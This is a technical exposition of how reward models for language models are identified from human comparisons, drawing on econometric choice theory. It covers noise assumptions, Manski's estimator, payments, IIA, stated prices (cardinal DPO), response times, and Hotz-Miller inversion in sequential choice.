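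Kallus also simulated what happens when the assumed shape is wrong. The simulated annotators followed a mixture of two logistic curves, as if half of them leaned towards the first answer shown and half towards the second. At the strongest lean, a reward gap of 1 produces a 56 percent majority and a gap of 2 produces a 94 percent majority. A Bradley-Terry model would estimate these gaps as 0.24 and 2.76, making the second more than eleven times the first. With 1,000 comparisons, DPO did well with no lean and got worse as the lean grew. A method that re-estimates the shape of the curve during training did best throughout. A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model showed a similar but noisier pattern. Kallus generated the choices by computer in both experiments, so the results show how much harm a wrong shape would do but not how far real annotators depart from the logistic.

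### What survives without the shape

Economists can drop almost every assumption about the noise if they only want to know which option people prefer. The basic result is from Charles Manski's 1975 and 1985 papers. *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice* (Komarova, 2026) states the condition for two options. The difference between the hidden terms must have a median of zero, and its distribution must be continuous and strictly increasing around zero, whatever the recorded features of the options. Then at least half of people choose A exactly when A's systematic utility is at least as high as B's.

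The noise can have any shape away from zero, and its size can vary by prompt. This is why, in the earlier example of the medication question and the clumsy phrase, the reward model got the order right on both prompts but got the gaps wrong.

Manski's maximum score estimator uses this result directly. It finds the utility function that correctly predicts the most recorded choices. *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) explains that the analyst gives up a unit for the estimates and learns only whether a choice probability is above or below one half. The estimates also converge at the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many choices instead of the usual four.

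If utility is a weighted sum of features, maximum score can still recover the relative weights. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) notes that Manski's proof requires a continuous feature that varies widely. Suppose annotators compare correct answers with shorter incorrect ones, and the reward falls by the same amount for every extra word. If the vote splits evenly when the correct answer is 400 words longer, then correctness offsets the penalty for 400 extra words. With only yes-or-no features, we could not vary the difference gradually to find where the vote splits evenly.

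A reward model is usually a large network, so this approach recovers much less. Kallus points out that under Manski's assumption any two rewards that agree on the winner of every pair are observationally equivalent. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for three answers fit the choices as well as rewards of 300, 2 and 1.9. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and τ is 1, training on the first set gives the best answer a probability of 71 percent, and training on the second makes it practically certain. The developer would learn which answer is better but not how much training should raise its probability.

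Even the ranking of the answers depends on the noise having a median of zero. Komarova shows that limited attention can move the threshold away from one half. Suppose one annotator in five never reads answer B and picks A by default. If the answers are equally good, A gets those 20 percent plus half of the other 80 percent, for a total of 60 percent. A 56 percent majority for A would then mean that B is better. Showing the answers in random order would fix this if annotators skip whichever answer comes second, but not if they skip the longer one.

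### Payments as a special regressor

Economists look for a special regressor when they want to recover the gaps between utilities as well as their order. A special regressor is a variable that adds directly to the utility of one option, has no other effect on the choice, is independent of the noise and varies widely. Matzkin (1992), in *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation …*, a paper on binary choice models, proved that choices between two options can identify both the utility function and the noise distribution without assuming a parametric form for either. Arthur Lewbel developed an estimator based on special regressors in 2000.

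To see how it works, suppose an experimenter attaches a payment of p euros to choosing answer B. Let g be the reward gap in favour of A, measured in euros, and let e be the noise. A person still chooses A if g + e is greater than p, so

share choosing A at payment p = probability that g + e > p.

Each payment reveals one point on the distribution of g + e, and a full range of payments reveals the whole distribution. If the noise has a median of zero, g is the payment at which half choose A and half choose B. Suppose that on each of two prompts, 90 percent choose A when nobody is paid. Paying people to choose B lowers A's share to 50 percent at 20 cents on the first prompt and at 3 euros on the second. A Bradley-Terry model would estimate a gap of 2.20 on both prompts, but the payments show that the second gap is fifteen times the first.

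The payments have to take many closely spaced values to identify a continuous noise distribution. *Identification of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models with Nonparametric Distribution of Unobservables* (Chen, 2017) cites Manski's observation that variables with only a few possible values cannot do this. Such variables determine the distribution at a few points but not between them.

The payments also have to be large enough. If the largest payment is 5 euros and 3 percent of people still choose A, the median gap doesn't change, but the mean could be almost anything. Those people might switch for 6 euros or for 6 million, and 6 million each would add 180,000 euros to the mean.

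In markets, price often serves this purpose. It varies a lot, and raising a train fare from 2 to 3 euros doesn't make the train faster. If the purchase is small relative to income, we can reasonably assume that each extra euro lowers utility by the same amount. Setting that amount to 1 means utility is measured in euros. However, prices are often not independent of the noise. For example, railways charge more when trains are popular for reasons the analyst may not observe. Prices can also affect utility apart from the money spent, since some people enjoy a wine more because it was expensive.

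A chatbot developer could come closest to this by paying annotators a random amount for choosing one of the two responses. Random assignment makes the payment independent of the noise, unlike most market prices. Small sums probably also add to utility roughly linearly. Varying the payment widely would be expensive on prompts where people feel strongly, but the developer could at least find the median on many others.

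The exclusion restriction is much harder to defend. An annotator may take a bonus on response B as a hint that the developer wants B to win, or she may stop reading and take the money. If half of the annotators choose whichever response pays at least 5 cents, A's share falls from 90 to 45 percent at 5 cents, whether the prompt is about a drug interaction or comma placement. The developer would conclude that the median gap is less than 5 cents for both prompts.

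Even a perfectly attentive annotator who turns down a bonus to choose the better response usually gets nothing from that response, whereas a commuter who pays extra for the train gets to ride it. The annotator's choice reveals what payment she would accept to give a wrong label, which may depend mainly on her honesty and on whether she expects someone to check.

A more credible design would make the choice matter to the person making it. Users with a real question could preview two responses, one with a random credit attached, and receive only the one they choose. This would measure what the response is worth to the user, given what the preview shows. It would not measure harm to anyone else, so it might work for recipe suggestions but not for instructions that could hurt a third party.

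### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The logit formula also assumes that the hidden terms of different options are independent of each other. Dividing one choice probability by another gives

P(i)/P(j) = exp(V(i) − V(j)),

which doesn't depend on what else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate it with guesses at a person's favourite pet. If half of people choose "dog" over "cat", the logit formula gives each word one half. If "feline" joins the list with the same utility, the formula gives each word one third. But a cat lover likes "cat" and "feline" for the same reason, so adding the synonym should split the cat vote and leave "dog" at one half.

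The same error can reverse the order of two rewards. In Xu and colleagues' example, 60 percent of people prefer one kind of response and 40 percent prefer another, and nobody cares which version of their preferred kind they get. If people choose from two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent. A logit model fitted to these choices gives the less popular kind the higher reward, by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. If people instead chose between one response of each kind, the model would correctly give the popular kind the higher reward, by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

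An experiment tested this with a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70 percent of the time and a concise one 30 percent. Each reward model learned from 800 choices. When each choice was between one GPT-3.5 response and one GPT-4 response, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 percent of test pairs. When each choice was between one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, its accuracy fell below 50 percent, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher.

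The formula predicts this reversal. The GPT-4 responses still won about 70 percent of the time, but those wins were split among three responses, so each got about 23 percent, compared with 30 percent for the single GPT-3.5 response. The experiment used simulated annotators and reports results for only one prompt, but the same arithmetic would apply wherever people are close to indifferent between similar responses.

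Ordinary pairwise training is less prone to this reversal because a pair has no third response to split the vote. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for when the reversal happens in a simple model with two kinds of response. If the starting model produces the popular kind 80 percent of the time and annotators choose from four sampled responses, training favours the unpopular kind unless more than 66 percent of people prefer the popular one. With two responses, the threshold is 50 percent, so training follows the majority.

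Similar responses can still cause problems when people compare them in pairs. Xu and colleagues also examine inclusive learning, a method that trains a language model to give each answer in proportion to how often people would choose it. Suppose the popular kind of answer has 10 possible wordings and the other kind has 100. To match a 60–40 split in every pair with one of each kind, each popular wording must have 1.5 times the probability of each unpopular one. The totals are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the model gives the popular kind only 13 percent of the time.

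Manski's result about order is also weaker when a menu has more than two options. Komarova reports that the more frequently chosen option then has the higher utility if the hidden terms are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them between options leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A menu with two similar responses and one different response violates this condition, because the similar responses share most of their hidden influences. She shows that without exchangeability, opposite rankings can in general produce the same choice probabilities.

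### The nearest Bradley-Terry model

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows which reward training produces when annotators do not follow the Bradley-Terry rule. Up to constants, the training loss is the average KL divergence between the true choice probability for each pair and the probability that the reward implies, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true probabilities by this measure.

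Suppose 90 percent of annotators choose A over B, 90 percent choose B over C, and 90 percent choose A over C. Under logistic noise, each majority implies a reward gap of 2.20. No reward fits all three, because the first two gaps would make the gap between A and C 4.39. If the three pairs are equally common, the closest model puts a gap of 1.63 between A and B and the same between B and C, and it predicts majorities of 84, 84 and 96 percent. If the developer collects ten times as many comparisons of A with C, both gaps shrink by more than a quarter, to 1.18, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

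This affects how developers interpret a learned reward. Collecting different pairs changes only the precision of the estimate, unless the model is wrong, in which case it also changes which reward is being estimated.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a way to measure the misfit. For any three answers to a prompt, add up the log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the log-odds are differences between scores, the sum is

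[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

In the example, the sum is 2.20 + 2.20 − 2.20 = 2.20. Wills and colleagues square this sum and average the squares over random triples of answers. They prove that the average is zero if and only if some reward reproduces all the choice probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula, apart from cases with probability zero.

As the example shows, preferences can fail the test even when A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Preferences with normal noise also fail it, since majorities of 90, 90 and 99.5 percent give a sum of −0.86. A larger network doesn't help, because no score can match log-odds that fail the test. The extra capacity only lets the network approximate the best available score more closely.

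### What a passed test leaves open

The triangle test is difficult to apply to existing data because it needs three answers to the same prompt and enough judgements of each pair to estimate the log-odds. C would beat A in about 1 in 100 comparisons under logistic noise and about 1 in 200 under normal noise, so a developer with only 100 comparisons of A with C could easily miss a real misfit.

With only three answers, even exact choice probabilities would not fully determine the noise distribution. Suppose 90 percent choose A over B, 73 percent choose B over C and 96 percent choose A over C. These numbers pass the triangle test almost exactly, with gaps of 2.2 and 1. But they also fit gaps of 10 and 1 if the noise has an unusual distribution that stays below 1 with probability 73 percent, below 10 with probability 90 percent and below 11 with probability 96 percent. Kallus's argument would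 rule out that distribution, but only with many different answers and the same noise distribution everywhere.

The test cannot detect some errors, even with unlimited data. If the noise scale differs between prompts, it divides all three log-odds in a triangle by the same number, so their sum is still zero. A bias that adds a fixed amount to each answer's score also leaves the sum at zero. For example, if annotators overrate long answers by half a unit per hundred words, each answer's bonus is added once and subtracted once. A mixed population might also happen to fit the formula.

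A Bradley-Terry model can even fit a dataset perfectly because of how the developer built it. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit is exact whenever the winning answer comes from one source and the losing answer comes independently from another, as when a developer labels every answer from a strong language model as preferred to every answer from a weak one. The score that fits is the log of the ratio between the strong model's probability of giving an answer and the weak model's. An answer that the strong model gives 20 percent of the time and the weak model 5 percent of the time scores log 4, or 1.39. This dataset would pass the triangle test even though no person had compared any of the answers.

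## Measuring how strongly people prefer one answer

A developer who has only a person's choices must make assumptions about noise to infer how strongly that person prefers one answer. The developer can add a second measurement, such as how much the person would pay for the answer they prefer, how much risk they would take to get it, or how long they take to decide. Each measurement can supply a unit for the strength of the preference, but each requires its own assumption.

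### Money as the unit

Economists usually take their unit from money. Suppose a commuter's systematic utility for option i is

V(i) = −α × fare(i) − γ × travel time(i) + other terms,

with travel time in units of ten minutes. If the journey becomes ten minutes shorter and the fare rises by w euros, her utility changes by γ − αw. She is exactly as well off as before when w = γ/α, so this ratio is her willingness to pay for ten minutes. In the earlier example of two cities, it was 2 euros in both, because the noise scale cancels. Dividing any other utility gap by α converts it into euros in the same way.

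The conversion works because α is a constant, so each extra euro of spending lowers utility by the same amount. Economists call such a utility quasi-linear. If instead a woman with savings of 10,000 euros has a utility equal to the logarithm of her savings, giving up 5,000 euros lowers her utility 138 times as much as giving up 50 euros, though the sum is only 100 times as large. The prices she would pay for large and small improvements are then not in proportion to their value. For 5 euros and 5 cents, the ratio of utility losses is 100.02, almost the same as the ratio of the sums. Linearity in money is therefore a fairly safe assumption for one person judging chatbot answers.

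### Why rankings are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the best available language model if its data only show which of two answers is better. Their proof needs just two models, M and N, which differ on two prompts. M gives the better answer to the first prompt, and N to the second. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on every prompt but still disagree about which model is better overall, because one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. They would label every pair identically, so the algorithm would return the same model to both, and it would be the wrong model for one of them however large the dataset.

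In their illustration, model A fixes a medical error in one answer, an improvement worth 100, and model B makes style improvements worth 0.2 each to two other answers. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is ahead by 99.6 in total value.

The theorem assumes that labels contain no noise. With noisy labels, choice frequencies could reveal the gaps if the noise were the same on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum argue that this is unrealistic, since nearly everyone would reject an obvious spelling error, just as they would reject dangerous medical advice. They add that most preference datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so the developer doesn't observe a frequency and has to rely on the network to pool similar pairs.

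The theorem is also about the worst case. If one model gives the better answer to every prompt, rankings are enough to find it.

### Asking labellers for a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If a labeller states a price w, training lowers the squared error

(r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w)².

They also replace r with the DPO score and call this method cardinal DPO. They prove that training on the resulting reward finds the best available model if there are unlimited accurate prices for all pairs and utility is linear in money.

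The two kinds of label can move a blend of models A and B in opposite directions. The blend gives A's answers with probability θ and B's with probability 1 − θ, and training starts from θ = 0.5. On each prompt, the DPO score of A's answer exceeds that of B's by s = τ log(θ/(1 − θ)). With one win for A and two for B, ordinary DPO sets σ(s) to 1/3, so s is −0.69 and the blend moves towards B. Cardinal DPO sets s to the average of 100, −0.2 and −0.2, which is 33.2, so the blend moves towards A.

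To test the idea, the researchers hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of judging language models. The labellers made more than 25,000 judgements of answer pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The instructions defined the price as the most a labeller would be happy to spend. Some labels instead use a reference improvement, assigned a value of 1, as the unit. Choosing an answer and stating a price took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing.

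The published examples look sensible. A labeller gave 6.34 to a proper explanation of common data structures when the alternative was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" got 0.13, since the other answer was also accurate.

Reward gaps learned from prices predicted the stated prices on held-out pairs with 56 percent lower squared error than reward gaps learned by ordinary DPO. Some advantage was likely because only the first method trains to reduce this error, but that training would have had little to learn from if the prices were pure noise.

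Whitfill and Slocum also note that the pooled prices have a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution, and count this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This argument is weak because Bradley-Terry requires a logistic distribution for the noise on a single pair, while the pooled prices also reflect real differences between pairs.

A smaller experiment tested the choice between models directly. Labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, Cardinal DPO was right in 44 (91.7 percent) and ordinary DPO in 16 (33.3 percent). The two counts add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as right when the labeller was indifferent.

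This is good evidence that prices contain information about trade-offs that rankings leave out, but the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller than measured. If labellers reached their overall verdicts by adding up their own prices, the result would also be better evidence that they were consistent than that their prices were right.

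The results were less clear when the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred answer in 51.6 percent of held-out pairs, against 51.1 percent for ordinary DPO. With the pairs weighted by price, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. Ordinary DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 66.7 percent against 55.6 percent. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, cardinal DPO won 5.9 percent of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 3.8 percent.

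These results used a penalty weight τ of 0.1 and depended heavily on that choice. At 0.01, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred answer in 65 percent of pairs and ordinary DPO in 50 percent. At 0.25, both favoured it in only 34 percent, which is worse than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum give no significance tests for the full-scale results. In a separate simulation, cardinal DPO achieved a 50 percent higher average reward than ordinary DPO, but there it learned from exact reward gaps rather than prices people had to come up with.

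### Hypothetical prices

The labellers never paid the prices they stated. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues as evidence that real and hypothetical payments usually give similar values. Across its 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, and some ratios were far higher. Economists call this overstatement hypothetical bias.

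If labellers overstated every price by 35 percent, the error would only change the unit. Uneven overstatement is more serious because it can change which option ranks higher. Suppose a labeller would really pay 2 dollars for a safety fix and 1.50 dollars for each of two style improvements, or 3 dollars for both. If she doubles her stated price for the safety fix because caring about safety sounds responsible, the fix appears to be worth 4 dollars, and training wrongly favours it over the two style improvements. We can't tell from a median ratio across studies of other goods whether this happens with chatbot answers.

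A developer could check by making some of the payments real. In a standard design, the labeller states the most she would pay for the better answer, and the experimenter then draws a random price. If the random price is no higher than hers, she pays it and gets the better answer. Otherwise she keeps her money. Overstating her value can only make her buy at a price she would rather refuse. As with randomized payments for choosing an answer, this works best when the labeller wants an answer to the question.

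The labellers also earned bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave them a reason to guess the common opinion instead of stating their own. They agreed about 67 percent of the time on a small set of pairs that several people judged.

### A dollar from different people

A dollar is usually worth more to a poor labeller than to a rich one. Suppose Anna earns 100,000 dollars a year, Ben earns 20,000, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their income. Anna would then pay five times as much as Ben for the same small gain in utility. A developer who trained a reward model on the amounts they would pay, without adjusting for income, would give Anna's judgements five times the weight of Ben's.

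Whitfill and Slocum instead divide each labeller's prices by the standard deviation of that labeller's prices. With a single labeller this is harmless, because it multiplies all the reward gaps by the same number. With several, it also changes how much each person's preferences count relative to the others'. If Anna and Ben care equally about the quality of answers, it corrects for Anna's income, but if Ben cares less, it inflates his preferences. The prices are the same in either case, so choosing how to weight different people's preferences is a value judgement.

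Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this problem by defining the goal as the developer's own preference. Differences in labellers' incomes are then a source of error, and dividing by the standard deviation is a reasonable way to reduce it. But the labellers stated what they themselves would pay, not what the improvement is worth to the developer.

Dividing by each labeller's standard deviation can also distort trade-offs between prompts, since only one labeller priced each pair in the training data. If Anna had judged mostly medical questions and Ben mostly limericks, the division would have made a typical improvement to a limerick count as much as a typical improvement to medical advice. Assigning prompts to labellers at random would prevent this on average. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) instead uses continuous scores from a language-model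 judge, which removes differences between labellers but makes the unit depend on the judge.

### Choices between lotteries

A developer can also use probabilities as the unit. Suppose a labeller can have either a model that certainly fixes a clumsy phrase or a model that fixes a medical error with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. If she is indifferent when p is 0.002, then

0.002 × value of the medical fix = value of the better phrase,

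so the medical fix is worth 500 times as much. Her income doesn't enter the calculation. This unit also suits the purpose well, because the value of a language model in Whitfill and Slocum's theory is already an average of rewards weighted by probabilities.

The method assumes what economists call independence, which means that if a person prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option. People often violate this assumption in experiments. They also find small probabilities hard to judge, and a labeller who answered 0.02 instead of 0.002 would reduce the ratio from 500 to 50. Whitfill and Slocum leave lottery choices to future work.

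### Decision time

Annotation software can record how long each choice takes at almost no cost, and people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model to turn this into a measure of strength. A person's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly over time, with an average speed equal to the utility gap u. She chooses the first answer if the evidence reaches a, and the second if it reaches −a. A higher a means she is more cautious. The model implies that

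probability of choosing the first answer = σ(2au),

average decision time = tanh(au) × a/u,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows both quantities when a is 1, with time in the model's own units.

| Utility gap | Share choosing the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
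| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Decision times are most useful when preferences are strong. Using choices alone, a developer could tell a gap of 2 from a gap of 4 only by counting the rare times people choose the answer they like less, but the average decision time falls by about half between the two gaps. If we code choosing the first answer as 1 and the second as −1, the average choice is tanh(au). Dividing it by the average time gives u/a. For a gap of 2 in the table, this is 0.964/0.482, or 2.

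The estimate u/a still depends on caution, a. If annotators are twice as cautious about medical questions, a doubles and the estimate halves. An estimate from choices alone would double, because it measures 2au. Multiplying the two estimates gives 2u², so the developer can recover the size of u without knowing a. Li and colleagues tried an estimator based on this idea, but it performed less consistently than the simple ratio. The model also still requires an assumption about the noise scale, because it fixes the size of the random movements at 1 for every prompt.

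In simulations based on three datasets of human choices and response times, Li and colleagues identified the best option more reliably with decision times than without them. The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these results show how much decision times would help if the model were right.

### Using times without a noise distribution

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, working paper 2018, published 2021) assumes much less about the noise. In its model, the decision time is T(v), where v is the size of the realized utility gap, including the hidden terms. T must be the same for every pair, but within some technical limits it can be any continuous function that falls as the gap grows.

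Suppose 60 of 100 people choose A over B. If the noise can have any distribution with a mean of zero, this majority does not show that A has the higher average utility, because the 40 who chose B might care much more. But if we also record how long each person takes to choose, and at every moment at least as many people have chosen A as have chosen B, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's.

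In the proof, everyone who has chosen A by a given moment has a realized gap in A's favour above some threshold, and everyone who has chosen B by then has a gap in B's favour above the same threshold. If A is never behind, gaps above any given threshold favour A at least as often as B, so the average gap cannot favour B. If the 40 people who choose B do so immediately while the other 60 hesitate, A falls behind early and the test is inconclusive.

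If the noise is symmetric, decision times also show which of two average gaps is larger. Suppose a share p of people choose A, and the average gap in A's favour is g. By symmetry, the share whose realized gap exceeds 2g equals the share whose gap is below zero, which is 1 − p. Those with gaps above 2g choose A fastest, and they make up a fraction (1 − p)/p of everyone who chooses A. The decision time at that percentile among people who choose A is therefore T(2g), which is shorter when g is larger.

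This could correct the error in the earlier example of the medication question and the clumsy phrase. The true gaps were 2 and 0.5, but because of unequal noise, only 62 percent chose the better medication answer, while 73 percent chose the better phrase. The relevant response times are the 61st percentile for the medication question, equal to T(4), and the 37th percentile for the phrase, equal to T(1). If T(v) is 12/v seconds, these are 3 and 12 seconds. From the shorter time for the medication question, the developer would correctly conclude that its gap is larger.

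But the example also shows that a common T is a strong assumption. It means that the pair of answers affects decision time only through the utility gap, which is an exclusion restriction. In this model, extra noise makes large realized gaps more common, so more decisions are quick. However, people who struggle to judge a technical answer about drugs seem more likely to slow down.

### When answers take minutes to read

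The exclusion restriction is more plausible for a choice between two snacks than for a choice between two long answers. Li and colleagues assume that the time each person needs to take in the options is the same for every pair. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) acknowledges that in language tasks this time may depend on the text.

Suppose annotators take 10 seconds to read a short pair of answers and 4 seconds to decide, but 120 seconds to read a long pair and 2 seconds to decide. If nearly all of them agree on each pair and they are equally cautious on both, the preference gap is inversely proportional to the decision time, so it is twice as large for the long pair. A developer who used the total times of 14 and 122 seconds would instead estimate that the long pair's gap is about one-ninth of the short pair's.

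Subtracting an estimate of the reading time would help only if the estimate were very accurate. An error of 10 percent on the long pair is 12 seconds, six times as long as the decision. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training loss for which small errors in the assumed reading time have very little effect on the learned reward, but a 12-second error is not small. They tested their method on synthetic data and preferences over images, where reading time is not an issue. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that decision times can help a model adapt to a new person's reward when choices alone cannot, but its model of response time leaves out reading.

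*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) tested response times as a measure of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. To limit the effect of reading speed, it compared times only between pairs of similar length judged by the same annotator. It trained the reward model to give the quicker judgement the larger reward gap. The model scored 47.2 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 52.6 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Ranking the judgements at random instead of by response time gave 47.7, so the times were no more useful than a random ranking.

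The correlations suggest why. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators, which the researchers used as a proxy for preference strength. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05. The recorded times also included other work, such as rating each answer's truthfulness and writing justifications, so this was not a clean test. A simpler task with short answers might give better results.

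Agreement among four annotators worked better as a measure of strength and raised the score to 55.6. However, agreement is another form of choice frequency. Four annotators might all reject both a misspelled word and a dangerous dose, so agreement cannot show which error matters more.

Eye tracking might separate the time annotators spend reading from the time they spend deciding. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) presents a dataset that records which words annotators look at while they compare two answers. A developer could use this kind of data to measure reading time directly instead of estimating it from text length. But people can decide while they read, and an annotator who decides halfway through the first answer may still read all of the second.

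## Fixing the reward of a reference action in sequential choice

The mechanic's choices have later consequences, unlike an annotator's choice between two answers. The probabilities of the mechanic's choices therefore reveal differences in the total value Q(s, a) rather than in the immediate reward.

### Counting the missing restrictions

With S states and A possible actions in each, a complete reward function has S × A entries. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the data provide only S × (A − 1) free numbers. Even an analyst who knows the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the noise distribution needs S more restrictions, one for each state. The engine example has four rewards and two probabilities, so it needs two more restrictions. With 90 mileage levels, it would need 90.

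Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, trace this result to two earlier works. In 1994 John Rust showed that a broad class of changes to the rewards leaves behaviour the same. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed, for a two-period model, which normalizations are enough to recover the rest.

Reward models for single answers also have one undetermined constant per prompt, but it doesn't affect the difference in reward between two answers to that prompt. In sequential choice, the undetermined constants can change the difference in reward between two actions.

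### Rewards that fit equally well

Let h(s) be any function of the state, and define a new reward

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′) | s, a] − h(s),

where E[h(s′) | s, a] is the average of h over the possible next states. The new reward works like a loan. It pays the mechanic in advance for reaching a state and takes the same amount back, with interest, once the mechanic is there. Starting from state s0, the added terms sum to

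[β h(s1) − h(s0)] + β [β h(s2) − h(s1)] + … = −h(s0).

Everything cancels except −h(s0), which was fixed before the first choice. The total for every plan therefore changes by the same amount, and the mechanic makes the same choices as before. Machine-learning researchers call this potential-based shaping, after a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues.

These are also the only rewards that fit. If two rewards imply the same choice probabilities, their Q values in each state differ by the same amount, h(s), for every action. Substituting this difference into Bellman's equation gives the formula above.

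If h(s) is the value of the state, V(s), the new reward is Q(s, a) − V(s), which in the logit model equals log π(a | s), the log of the probability of choosing a in state s. An agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead, because every state has the same value, log(1) = 0. Yet its choices match those of a person who plans years in advance. Rawat and Rust call this a "trivial estimator" because anyone can compute it from the choice probabilities and it always fits perfectly.

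The table shows how much the rewards can vary without changing the mechanic's choice probabilities. If the mechanic has standard Gumbel noise with a mean of zero, every row implies exactly the same monthly replacement probabilities, which are 23.6 percent for low-mileage engines and 48.8 percent for high-mileage engines.

| Assumption | Keep, low mileage | Replace, low mileage | Keep, high mileage | Replace, high mileage |
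|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing is worth −0.5 (true) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Replacing is worth 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Keeping is worth 0 | 0 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.61 |
| The two actions average 0 | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Reward is the log-probability | −0.27 | −1.44 | −0.67 | −0.72 |

At high mileage, keeping the engine brings 0.7 more this month than replacing it under the true reward, but 0.61 less under the reward in the third row. So the data do not even identify which of two actions in the same state has the higher immediate reward.

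### The Hotz-Miller inversion

Economists usually supply the missing restrictions by choosing a *reference action* in each state and assuming they know its reward. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 how to work backwards from choice probabilities to values, and the remaining rewards then follow in three steps. In this example, the reference action is replacement, with its true reward of −0.5.

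The first step is to turn choice probabilities into value differences. Under the logit formula, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their Q values. At high mileage, the log-odds of keeping the engine rather than replacing it are log(0.512/0.488), so keeping it has a total value 0.05 higher. At low mileage, the difference is 1.17.

The second step finds the value of each state. Write a_s for the reference action in state s. Since log π(a_s | s) = Q(s, a_s) − V(s), Bellman's equation for the reference action gives

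V(s) = r(s, a_s) + β E[V(s′) | s, a_s] − log π(a_s | s).

Everything here except V is known, and there is one equation per state. The last term measures how much better off the mechanic is for having other options. If the mechanic rarely takes the reference action, those options must be good. A replaced engine starts the next month at low mileage, so

V(low) = −0.5 + 0.9 V(low) + 1.443, which gives 9.43, and

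V(high) = −0.5 + 0.9 × 9.43 + 0.717 = 8.70.

The third step subtracts next month's discounted value from an action's total value to get its immediate reward. Keeping a high-mileage engine has a total value of 8.70 + log(0.512) = 8.03. Next month's discounted value is 0.9 × 8.70 = 7.83, which leaves an immediate reward of 0.20. The same calculation gives 1 for keeping a low-mileage engine. Both rewards match the first row of the table.

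The method needs people to take the reference action often enough for the analyst to measure its probability. Suppose the mechanic replaced low-mileage engines once in 1,000 months, and the analyst estimated two in 1,000. The estimate of V(low) would be 6.9 too low, and the estimated reward for keeping such an engine would be 1.0 too low. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020), which carries out these steps with neural networks, suggests setting a floor on very small probabilities. The floor keeps the estimates stable but affects the recovered rewards.

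### One free zero and many claims

Arcidiacono and Miller prove that the analyst can pick any action in each state, assign it any value, and find rewards for the other actions that fit the choices equally well. For this reason Kang calls the assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction". No choice data could contradict it, but whether it is harmless depends on which values the analyst assigns.

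Setting the reward of replacement to 0 is wrong by 0.5 in both states, which only raises every reward by 0.5. Setting the reward of keeping the engine to 0 is wrong by 1 in one state and by 0.2 in the other, which distorts the other rewards in the row. So only one of the S assigned values is a free choice of zero. The other S − 1 are assumptions about how the reference action's reward changes from state to state.

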